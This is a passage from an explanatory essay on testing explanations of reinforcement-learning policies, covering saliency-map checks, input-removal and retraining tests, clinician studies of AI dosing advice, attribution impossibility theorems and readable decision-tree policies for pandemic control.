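- LIME divides the image into segments, deletes combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.
- SARFA counts only changes that are specific to the chosen action.

Randomizing the weights changed most of the maps a great deal. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when only the output layer was random, although that layer affects the action most directly. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The cause was the formula, which sums the changes in the scores of all actions. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's score made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

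LIME also looked bad on one of the three similarity measures, but this result was probably misleading. That measure responds to the edges between segments, and LIME uses the same segments for a given image whatever the network's weights are.

A method that fails the test has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that its explanations are right. For example, a log-linear policy's table of weights passes automatically because randomizing the policy randomizes the table, yet the sign of a single weight in it may be meaningless.

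### Degrading the inputs in order of importance

A more demanding test removes inputs according to how the explanation ranks them. If the ranking is correct, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the policy's output quickly, while removing the lowest-ranked ones should barely change it.

Huber and colleagues used the reverse procedure. They started with an image whose pixels were all black or random, restored 84 pixels at a time in the order given by the saliency map, and plotted how fast the agent's output recovered. The map's score is the area under this curve. They measured two outputs: the estimated value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual choice in that state.

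No method did well in every version of the test, even though the researchers searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that would. Occlusion Sensitivity's scores for Pac-Man, measured on the estimated value, show why.

| Saliency map | Image starts black | Image starts random |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with gray patches | close to the random map | 2.98 |
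| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With black patches, the method scored almost six times as high as a random map in one version and lower than a random map in the other. Gray patches reversed the result. A high score therefore shows mainly that the test and the method remove information in the same way. In two of the games, random maps beat all the methods in the main comparison when the starting image was random and the output was the advantage.

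The best method also depended on which output was being explained. SARFA did best on the advantage, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were better suited to the estimated value. In the maps the researchers inspected, SARFA never highlighted the game's displayed score, but the other methods regularly did. Both results can be right, because the displayed score helps to predict the return but may have no bearing on the next move.

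*XRL-Bench* extended such tests to policies that observe lists of numbers, as a pandemic policy does. Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on four games with between 4 and 520 inputs. In one test, they zeroed the inputs that a method ranked highest and checked how often the action stayed the same. In another, they added a little random noise to those inputs and measured how much the output changed.

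The two tests often disagreed. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, the researchers' own method, TabularSHAP, ranked first when they set inputs to zero and sixth when they added noise. TabularSHAP explains a set of decision trees that imitates the policy. The trees' output changes in steps rather than gradually, which may be why they capture large changes better than small ones. Zero is also a misleading choice in this game because an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, not that its angle is unknown.

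In Flappy Bird, where the right action is usually to do nothing, six of the seven methods would have done better with their rankings reversed. Setting the inputs ranked as important to zero changed the action less often than setting those ranked as unimportant to zero.

Removing an explanation's top inputs and keeping only those inputs are two tests that can favor different explanations. Suppose a policy closes schools with a probability of 0.6 if infections or deaths are high, and low vaccination adds 0.4 to that probability. Today all three conditions hold, so the schools close for certain. One explanation names infections as the main reason and another names vaccination. If removing an input means treating its condition as false, removing infections leaves the probability at 1 because deaths are still high, while removing vaccination lowers it to 0.6. This test favors the vaccination explanation.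 Keeping only infections gives a probability of 0.6 and keeping only vaccination gives 0.4, so the other test favors the infections explanation.

| Main reason | Probability without that input | Probability with only that input |
|---|---|---|
| infections | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| vaccination | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Removing infections changes nothing, because deaths are also high, so the removal test favors vaccination. A test that keeps only one input favors infections. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, which checks whether attributions predict the effects of specified changes. They argue that the criteria differ because the word "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that these choices should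 depend on the explanation's purpose. The removal test is the relevant one if an official wants to know what would have kept the schools open.

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers often remove an input and measure how the agent's reward changes, rather than how its action changes. This adds another source of error, because the test can miss an input that the policy is sensitive to. For example, a lockdown policy may react strongly to an input late in an epidemic, when its reaction hardly affects the total reward.

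All these tests can give the policy unrealistic inputs, such as compartments that no longer add up to the whole population. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Few trained policies meet the second condition, since their training rarely includes missing inputs.

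### Policies with a known answer

The cleanest way to test a method is to apply it to a policy whose dependence on its inputs is already known. Beechey and Şimşek did something similar when they compared their approximate Shapley values with exact ones in a small game. That comparison tests the approximation, but not whether a Shapley value answers the reader's question.

To test a method for explaining a pandemic policy, an analyst could handwrite a policy that responds only to infections and the date, run it in the simulator, and apply the method to the records. If the method reports a strong response to vaccination, it cannot show which inputs a policy's formula uses. Conditional Shapley values would fail this test because they give credit to inputs that are correlated with the ones the formula uses. A method that succeeds on a simple handwritten policy may still fail on a large network.

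Editing a trained network brings the test closer to real policies. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid obstacles and reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. They computed attributions for one of the network's inner layers and found components that seemed to detect particular objects, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. If so, removing the buzzsaw component should make the agent run into buzzsaws but leave its other abilities intact. They changed the weights so that the next layer no longer received that component, and tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

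| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| buzzsaw component removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Both predictions came true. After one edit, failures at buzzsaws became 34 times as common, with no comparable rise in other failures. The other edit was a little less precise, since failures at enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

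The experiment also showed that the explanation, though right about the component, was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.20% of levels, far more than after the edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Some attributions in the same network had the wrong sign, such as a buzzsaw that seemed to raise the expected reward. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated inputs are responsible, as in the governors' table of weights. If coins and long walls always appear together, the network could add 3 percentage points to the estimated chance of success for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, which gives the same total as adding 1 for each.

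### Changing a variable in the simulator

The direct way to test an explanation about a variable in the world is to change that variable and see what happens. Researchers have rarely done this. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behavior, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 equated the highlighted areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained what the agent had learned. Only three had further experimental support. For one, the researchers produced more saliency maps from other runs, and for the other two they manipulated the image, for example by adding an object.

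Some of the claims could not be tested. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are highlighted, so the agent has learned to recognize a particular feature, which makes it behave in a particular way. Each part then suggests something to check.

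They tested three claims of their own with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move objects and change the score. Toybox draws the new image by the game's usual rules, so the agent sees a legitimate game image instead of a blurred one. They repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map.

Atrey and colleagues tested a claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight it, so people have inferred that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the highlighting on the tunnel grew weaker as the tunnel moved left and stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.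 The highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the claim did not hold in general.

Another claim was that an agent used the displayed score to guide its route in Amidar, a game where the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The claim was based on maps that often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers fixed the score at one value, reset it occasionally, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward to some extent, often because the agent died earlier, yet the highlighting stayed nearly the same. Across the four changes, the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in highlighting was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how changing it would affect the agent's play.

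The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent avoids enemies by responding to the ones close to it. This claim came from an observer's impression that nearby enemies were highlighted more, but 1,000 recorded frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its highlighting. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their highlighting.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their Breakout and enemy tests support this conclusion about the maps, but provide less evidence about the agents, because both tests measured how the highlighting changed rather than how the agents moved. The agent in the enemy test may well avoid nearby enemies. Testing that would require moving an enemy and recording the agent's next action.

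*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests explanations against the policy's actions. The researchers trained three policies for Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Language models explained the policies' decisions in 41 situations, in most cases using tools such as Shapley values. A separate language model turned each explanation into five predictions of what the policy would do if the state changed in a particular way. The researchers then made each change, ran the policy and counted the correct predictions.

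| Explanations from | Correct predictions | Fluency, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a dashboard of standard tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| a language model without a structured procedure | 14% | 0.99 |
| a language model that reconsidered its own draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| a language model that tested its claims on the policy | 46% | 0.97 |

The language models' explanations all read about equally well, so readers could not have identified the better ones by their style. Asking the model to reconsider its draft hardly helped. It helped more to divide the draft into separate claims, test the doubtful ones by editing the state, and drop those that failed. Part of this gain arises because the method and the benchmark both rely on editing the state. The 46% is not the share of true statements, because some explanations lead to easier predictions than others.

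Kim and colleagues used policies with unusual goals because, on familiar tasks, a reader can often predict a model's output from general knowledge and then give the explanation credit for it. The same would happen with a lockdown policy, since anyone would guess that it tightens restrictions when infections surge. Only predictions that a well-informed person would get wrong without the explanation can test it.

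### Removing an input and retraining

Retraining avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs. The researcher deletes an input, trains a new policy without it and compares its reward with the original policy's. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a version for classifiers that removes inputs in order of claimed importance. Shanklin and colleagues leave this procedure out of their framework because it changes the model, whereas the other criteria apply to a fixed one.

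If retraining without an input causes a clear loss of reward that persists over many random seeds, that is strong evidence that the original policy used the input. If the original policy had ignored it, the same policy would still be available without the input, so good training should find one at least as good.

Finding no loss is much weaker evidence, because the new policy may get the same information elsewhere. For example, the test would be useless for the governors' recovered count, because the other compartments determine it. Removing the count would leave welfare unchanged even if the published governors relied heavily on it.

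### Whether a correct explanation helps anyone

None of these tests show whether people make better decisions with an explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied this with 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the doses recommended by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, or those recommended doses with a list of the five most important inputs.

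| Additional information | Average change in fluid dose, ml per hour |
|---|---|
| other doctors' doses | 70 |
| policy's recommendation | 90 |
| recommendation with explanation | 85 |

The recommendation changed the doctors' prescriptions, but explaining it did not increase its influence. The result for the other drug was similar. Doctors who rated the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped. Some doctors said the listed inputs made no physiological sense.

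Their complaint may have been justified. The policy sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one pair of doses for each group. The explanation ranked a patient's measurements by how close they were to the group's average, so it showed which measurements were typical of the group, but not which ones, if different, would have changed the dose. The study therefore provides little evidence about how doctors would respond to a real sensitivity.

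Greater influence is also the wrong goal if the advice is bad. A follow-up, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients, and the recommended doses were dangerous for two of them. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, they caught 92% of the dangerous ones.

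The explanations seem to have had little to do with this. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the gaze of 19 doctors in such a simulation. Doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was dangerous, but almost all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out some extra attention to the explanations. The researchers had also invented the recommendations, so the explanations did not describe any real policy. It is still unknown whether a faithful explanation would help doctors more than an unfaithful one.

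### A test of the pandemic claim

Trott and colleagues report no experiment that tests their claim about recoveries and vaccinations. Such a test would take little compute, because it mostly involves running existing policies.

The first step is to make the claim precise enough to test. "Respond strongly" could mean that moving 10% of a state's residents from susceptible to vaccinated would lower the expected stringency level by at least one, on most days and in at least nine of the 10 trained policies. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the researchers should choose them before seeing the results. The claim would fail if the level rose, if it hardly changed, or if the direction of the change differed among the 10 policies.

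For recoveries, the simulator itself can produce suitable states. An analyst would start two epidemics on the same date with equal numbers of infected people, but with 10% more of the population already recovered in one. The simulator's equations would determine deaths and output. Giving each policy both starting states would show how much it relaxes when more people have recovered.

Vaccination needs a further experiment because the vaccinated share rises with the date. The analyst can delay the first doses by 60 days, from January to March 2021, without retraining the policies. In an invented example, three governors all set level 6 when vaccination begins on the original date and reach level 4.2 after 60 days, when 18% of people are vaccinated. One responds to the vaccinated share, one to the date, and one equally to both.

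| Governor responds to | Level on March 13, original timetable | Level on March 13, doses delayed |
|---|---|---|
| vaccinated share | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| date | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| both equally | 4.2 | 5.1 |

If the published policies behaved like the governor in the second row, the claim about vaccination would be wrong. A full simulation would confound the comparison, since fewer vaccinations lead to more infections, which also affect the policy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, because it changes more than the variable of interest. The analyst should therefore start with recorded days from the original run and return the vaccinated people to the susceptible compartment, leaving everything else unchanged. A full simulation can then show how the governors would cope with a late vaccination campaign.

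These experiments would show how the published policies respond, but testing the abstract's claim about what makes policies successful requires retraining. The analyst would train one set of governors as before and another whose weights cannot distinguish vaccinated or recovered people from susceptible ones, after allowing for deaths and output. Vaccination would start on a different date in each training run, so that neither set could use the date as a substitute. If the restricted governors achieved the same welfare, a strong response to recoveries and vaccinations would not be necessary for success.

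## What input sensitivities do not explain

If those experiments confirmed the published account that the simulated governors relax restrictions as people recover, officials would know how these policies respond. They still wouldn't know why the policies respond that way, or what would happen if a real government did the same.

### The assumptions behind a response

In the simulator that Trott and colleagues built, people who recover are permanently immune. With a transmission rate of 0.1 and a recovery rate of 1/14, infections grow only while more than 71% of the population is susceptible. Once 30% have recovered, infections fall without tighter restrictions, so a governor can relax them. If immunity faded and half of those people could catch the disease again, 85% of the population would be susceptible, and infections would grow by 1.4% a day, doubling about every seven weeks. A governor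 with the published weights would still observe 30% recovered and relax as before, with the same sensitivity to recoveries but no longer a good reason for it.

In the simulator, a given stringency level also always has the same effect on transmission. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may comply less with a second round of strict measures. The simulated governors started out stricter than the real ones and relaxed sooner, which is a safer plan if a second lockdown is sure to work as well as the first.

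A policy's responses also depend on its objective. Trott and colleagues set each government's weight on health relative to output by assuming that it had been maximizing their welfare formula in 2020 and choosing the weight that best fitted its record. When they quadrupled the federal government's relative weight on health, its subsidies rose from \$35 billion to \$4.4 trillion, and the governors became stricter.

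A study of England shows the same dependence. In *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) developed policies that choose among four levels of restriction based on the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care. Each patient adds a penalty of one point a day, and the penalty for strict measures grows the longer they last. The tenth day of a full lockdown carries the same penalty as 1,600 patients in intensive care when the weight on restrictions is 0.2, and the same as 6,400 when it is 0.8. At the higher weights, the policies tended to avoid strict measures, even when this meant more patients.

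A researcher can test which of a policy's responses depend on a simulator assumption by changing the assumption and retraining the policy. If governors trained in a simulator where immunity fades quickly still relaxed restrictions as recoveries rose, permanent immunity could not be the explanation. Running the published governors in that simulator would not test this, because they were trained in the original one.

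### Rules that override the policy

Once a governor changed its stringency level, the simulation blocked further changes until 28 days later. During that period, no input affected the action, however large its weights.

The number of blocked days depends on how often the policy would change its mind. A governor draws a level at random each day. If it has a probability $p$ of drawing a level other than the current one, it waits $1/p$ days on average, counting the day of the change, and then spends 27 days blocked. The blocked share is therefore

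$$\frac{27}{27 + 1/p}.$$

This is 93% for $p = 0.5$ and 57% for $p = 0.05$. Most days are blocked unless the policy assigns at least 96% probability to its current level.

The rule also changes the average level. If a policy gives level 4 a probability of 0.9 and level 5 a probability of 0.1 every day, its expected action is 4.1. Under the rule, it stays at level 4 for 37 days on average before it draws a 5, and then at level 5 for about 28 days. Level 5 is in force 43% of the time, so the average level is 4.43.

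If a rise in infections doubled the probability of level 5, the expected action would rise by 0.10, but the average level in force would rise by only 0.04. An exact derivative of the policy would overstate the effect on the restrictions in force by a factor of almost three.

Analyzing the policy and the rule together solves this problem. The inputs then include the number of days since the last change, and the output is the level in force over the following weeks. Analysts should also report sensitivities separately for the days when a governor can change the level, because a data error on one of those days can determine the level for four weeks.

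### How actions change later inputs

A sensitivity describes one decision, but each decision changes the figures behind later ones. Two invented governments show how much this can matter. Both start at level 5 with one person per 1,000 infected. For simplicity, 80% of the population stays susceptible throughout. The transmission rate is 0.10 at level 5 and falls by 0.01 for each additional level, after the 29-day delay in the pandemic simulator. Over 29 days, the number of infected people is multiplied by

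$$\left(1 + 0.8\,\beta - \tfrac{1}{14}\right)^{29},$$

which is 1.28 at level 5. One government stays at level 5. The other reviews its level every 29 days and adds one level for each additional infected person per 1,000, with fractions allowed.

| Day | Fixed government: infected per 1,000 | Responsive government: level | Responsive government: infected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
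| 29 | 1.28 | 5.28 | 1.28 |
| 58 | 1.64 | 5.64 | 1.64 |
| 87 | 2.10 | 5.97 | 1.97 |
| 116 | 2.69 | 6.18 | 2.18 |
| 145 | 3.45 | 6.23 | 2.23 |
| 174 | 4.42 | 6.17 | 2.17 |

The first response, on day 29, is only about a quarter of a level, and because of the delay it has no effect for another month. By day 174 the responsive government has half as many infections, although it was never more than 1.23 levels stricter. Its sensitivity is one level per additional infected person per 1,000 on every review day. This sensitivity alone is not enough to predict the result, which also depends on the delay, the effect of the measures and the growth of the epidemic.

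An analyst can find the consequences of a response by starting two simulations from the same state with the same random draws, changing one input in one of them, and recording how far the epidemics diverge. Outcome attributions, described earlier, divide the return for a similar purpose. Both depend on how accurately the simulator predicts the effects of measures, whereas computing a sensitivity requires only the policy and a state.

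### Responses to the past

Some policies have a memory. A recurrent neural network, for example, carries a set of numbers from each decision to the next. In a very simple version, the memory $m_t$ is a running average of the number of infected people per 1,000, $x_t$:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t, \qquad \text{level}_t = 4 + m_t$$

If today's number of infected rises by one, today's level rises by 0.1. If the number stays one higher, the level is 0.52 higher after a week and 0.95 higher after four weeks, and the difference approaches 1. The one-step sensitivity is a tenth of this eventual response.

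A one-step sensitivity can overstate the effect of a lasting change. For example, a policy that sets the level to $5 + x_t - x_{t-7}$, where $x_t$ is the number of infections on day $t$, reacts to growth over the past week. Its one-step sensitivity to $x_t$ is 1, but a lasting increase in infections has no effect on the level after seven days.

Automatic differentiation can work backward through earlier decisions as well as through the network's layers. In the first example, it gives a derivative of $0.1 \times 0.9^k$ for the infected number $k$ days ago, and these derivatives sum to 1. In a real recurrent network they depend on the whole history, so the analyst has to choose histories as well as states. *POETREE* (2022) instead models doctors' decisions with decision trees that change as information about the patient accumulates.

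A policy without memory may lack information it needs. When a thousand patients are in intensive care, the right measures depend on whether the number is rising or falling, but a policy that observes only the current number must respond the same way in both cases. Iannucci and colleagues' policies have this limitation. The researchers note that the usual proofs that Q-learning converges assume the input contains everything relevant to the future. The intensive-care count does not, so they checked convergence by experiment.

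Past data still influence these policies, because the researchers' program updates its model of the epidemic and plans again every 10 days. A surge last month can therefore change today's action by changing the policy itself. A sensitivity computed from the current policy does not measure this influence.

### What the inputs measure

The simulated governors observe exact counts, but no real government knows how many people are infected. Trott and colleagues did not know either when they fitted the simulator. They worked backward from cumulative deaths $D_t$, using the simulator's fixed death and recovery rates:

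$$R_t = \frac{D_t}{0.02} = 50\,D_t, \qquad I_t = 14\,(R_{t+1} - R_t) = 700\,(D_{t+1} - D_t)$$

If a government gave the trained policy estimates of this kind, "infections" and "recoveries" would both be multiples of deaths. Ten deaths that a hospital reported late would look like 7,000 more infected people. If the true death rate were 1%, there would be twice as many infected people as estimated.

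Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, treat the true epidemic as hidden and describe the available figures as

$$o_t \sim \Omega(o_t \mid x_t, a_{t-1}).$$

The observation $o_t$ is a random draw that depends on the true state $x_t$ and on the previous action $a_{t-1}$, because measures can affect who gets tested and what people report. It can be far from the true state. Memon and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation put the figure at nearly 90%. In their simulations, misreporting led the authority to overestimate compliance and respond too weakly or too late, so transmission took longer to control.

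Such errors can even reverse a policy's response to the true epidemic. If testing finds a fraction $q$ of the infected share $I$, the reported share is $qI$, which changes with true infections at the rate

$$\frac{d(qI)}{dI} = q + I\,\frac{dq}{dI}.$$

Suppose infections rise from 2% to 3% of the population, but overloaded laboratories and closed test sites reduce the fraction of infections detected from 50% to 30%. The reported share of the population infected then falls from 1.0% to 0.9%. A policy that tightens restrictions when reported infections rise would relax them while the epidemic grows, even though its published sensitivity to reported infections would still be correct.

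Memon and colleagues propose simulating the epidemic and its reporting separately, so that researchers can judge policies by their effect on true infections. They concede that true infections, behavior and reporting errors are hard to tell apart in real data. In *Neetyabhas*, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies to cope with errors, using a simulated community of 1,000 people where counts were inaccurate and some people ignored the rules. The new algorithms did about as well as standard ones when there was little noise, and better when there was more. This ranking is based on a score that combines the height of the peaks with the variation between runs, because average rewards did not distinguish the algorithms.

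Training of this kind may produce a better policy, but an explanation of that policy would still refer to reported figures. In a simulator that models reporting, an analyst can give the policy's sensitivity to both the reported number of infections and the true number. People usually mean the second when they say that a policy responds to infections.

### An impossibility theorem for attributions

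The problems so far would remain even if an explanation described the policy perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit, that Shapley values and some similar attributions cannot, in general, show what a model would do if an input changed.

In an invented example, three policies set a stringency level from a single input, the infected share. This share is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4%, and today it is 2%.

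| Policy near today's state | 0% | 1% | 2% (today) | 3% | 4% | Shapley value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tightens as infections rise | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | +1 |
| does not respond | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| loosens as infections rise | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | +1 |

All three policies set level 6 today and average level 5, so the Shapley value is +1 for each. Someone who sees only this value cannot tell whether one more percentage point of infections would raise the level, lower it or leave it unchanged.

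The theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness and linearity. Completeness is their name for efficiency, the Shapley axiom about the total. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. This condition extends the example to models with many inputs. Marginal Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a reference state.

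The argument also depends on two assumptions about the setting. First, the reference states must include values of the input outside the range of changes in question, such as 0% and 4% in the table. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behavior of interest near today's state with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not.

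Now suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behavior near today's state, such as "does not respond" and "tightens". The true positive rate is the probability of concluding "tightens" when that is correct, and the false positive rate is the probability of concluding it when the model does not respond. Taking the worst case over all models that fit each description, the theorem states that

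$$\text{true positive rate} \le \text{false positive rate}.$$

No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. The proof shows that for any attribution and any behavior near the current state, some model has both that attribution and that behavior.

The theorem doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values when inputs are correlated, because they can then assign credit to an input the formula doesn't use, which violates the linearity condition. The problem in the table still applies to them, though, because conditional and marginal Shapley values are identical when there is only one input.

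Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained networks, where the worst case might not arise. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. From the attributions, they tried to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded much to the input at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Plain derivatives and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. None of these networks was a trained policy, although the tabular datasets, most with about ten inputs, resemble what a lockdown policy observes.

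For small enough changes, the derivative always shows correctly whether a model responds. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model at many values of the input. If the model's steepness has a known limit, a response of a given size must span some minimum range of inputs, so each additional run lowers the chance of missing it. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

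The theorem therefore limits what people can infer from a published list of Shapley values, but not what they can learn with access to the policy. This is a strong argument for publishing the policy, or at least its responses to specified changes, along with any attributions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if just one group of inputs is correlated. Its positive result for attributions to groups of inputs supports the earlier remedy of grouping linked inputs.

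### Policies simple enough to read whole

If a policy is short enough to read, nobody has to infer its responses from attributions. But *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) points out that the best policy for a problem may not have a readable structure, so requiring one may reduce performance.

In one pandemic simulation, it apparently did not. Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable AI for policy-making in pandemics*, evolved decision trees for a simulated population of 1,000 people. Their program repeatedly mutated a set of 45 trees and kept a changed tree only if it did better than the one it came from. Q-learning chose the action at the end of each branch. The trees could use 12 inputs and choose among five stages of restriction, from 0 to 4. The best tree used only two inputs:

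| Share of people never infected | Known infections | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| more than 90% | none | 0 (no restrictions) |
| more than 90% | at least one | 3 |
| 90% or less | any number | 2 |

The best tree's average return in tests was −1.11, where 0 is the best possible. A neural network policy from earlier work scored about −5, which Custode and Iacca estimated from published plots because the network was not available. They chose the best tree by its test score, which somewhat overstates its performance, but the average over all ten runs was −1.67 and the worst tree scored −2.43. Larger trees were no better. The five most complex averaged −1.96 and the other five −1.39.

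Once 10% of people have had the disease, the tree keeps stage 2 in force forever, even after the last patient recovers, because the share of people never infected cannot rise. Reading the tree reveals this flaw, but its score does not, and neither would a table of average derivatives, which would contain only zeros.

Readers also need to know what the inputs mean. Custode and Iacca describe the second input as the number of people infected since the start of the simulation, but their results suggest that it counts current infections. A cumulative count could never return to zero, so restrictions would continue from the first known case to the end. Under their reward formula, 100 days at stage 2 would subtract about 2.5 points, more than twice what the tree lost on average. If the return is a plain sum of daily rewards, the tree must have spent most days without restrictions.

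Even this tree doesn't explain why its rules work. Custode and Iacca can only hypothesize that stage 2 is there to stop the virus from spreading quickly once many people have had it.

Threshold rules are simpler still. Iannucci and colleagues compared a readable rule of this kind with Q-learning for England. The rule has three thresholds for the number of intensive-care patients, and restrictions go up one level as the count passes each threshold. The Q-learning policy divides the count into 200 ranges and estimates the value of each of the four restriction levels in every range, which makes 800 numbers. Over 300 days from August 2020, with 10 repetitions, both policies greatly reduced the load on intensive care compared with the real measures.

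With a weight of 0.2 on the cost of restrictions, the two policies earned almost the same reward. With weights of 0.5 and 0.8, Q-learning earned more, and its results varied less between repetitions. Iannucci and colleagues plot the rewards but do not list them, so it is hard to quantify how much less the simpler rule earned.

Some of that gap came from the threshold search. To save computing time, the researchers searched the full range of thresholds only once and then only near the previous choice, so a poor start could affect the rest of the run. Repeating the full search at every decision would show how much of the gap remains.

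The Q-learning policy is also less opaque than one might expect from its 800 numbers, because it has only one input. A chart of the level it chooses for each of the 200 ranges would show everything it does at a given moment. The chart might be irregular, with a stricter level for 900 patients than for 1,000, whereas the threshold rule can never loosen as the count rises. Both policies change during the epidemic, so describing all 300 days completely would take 30 charts or 30 sets of thresholds.
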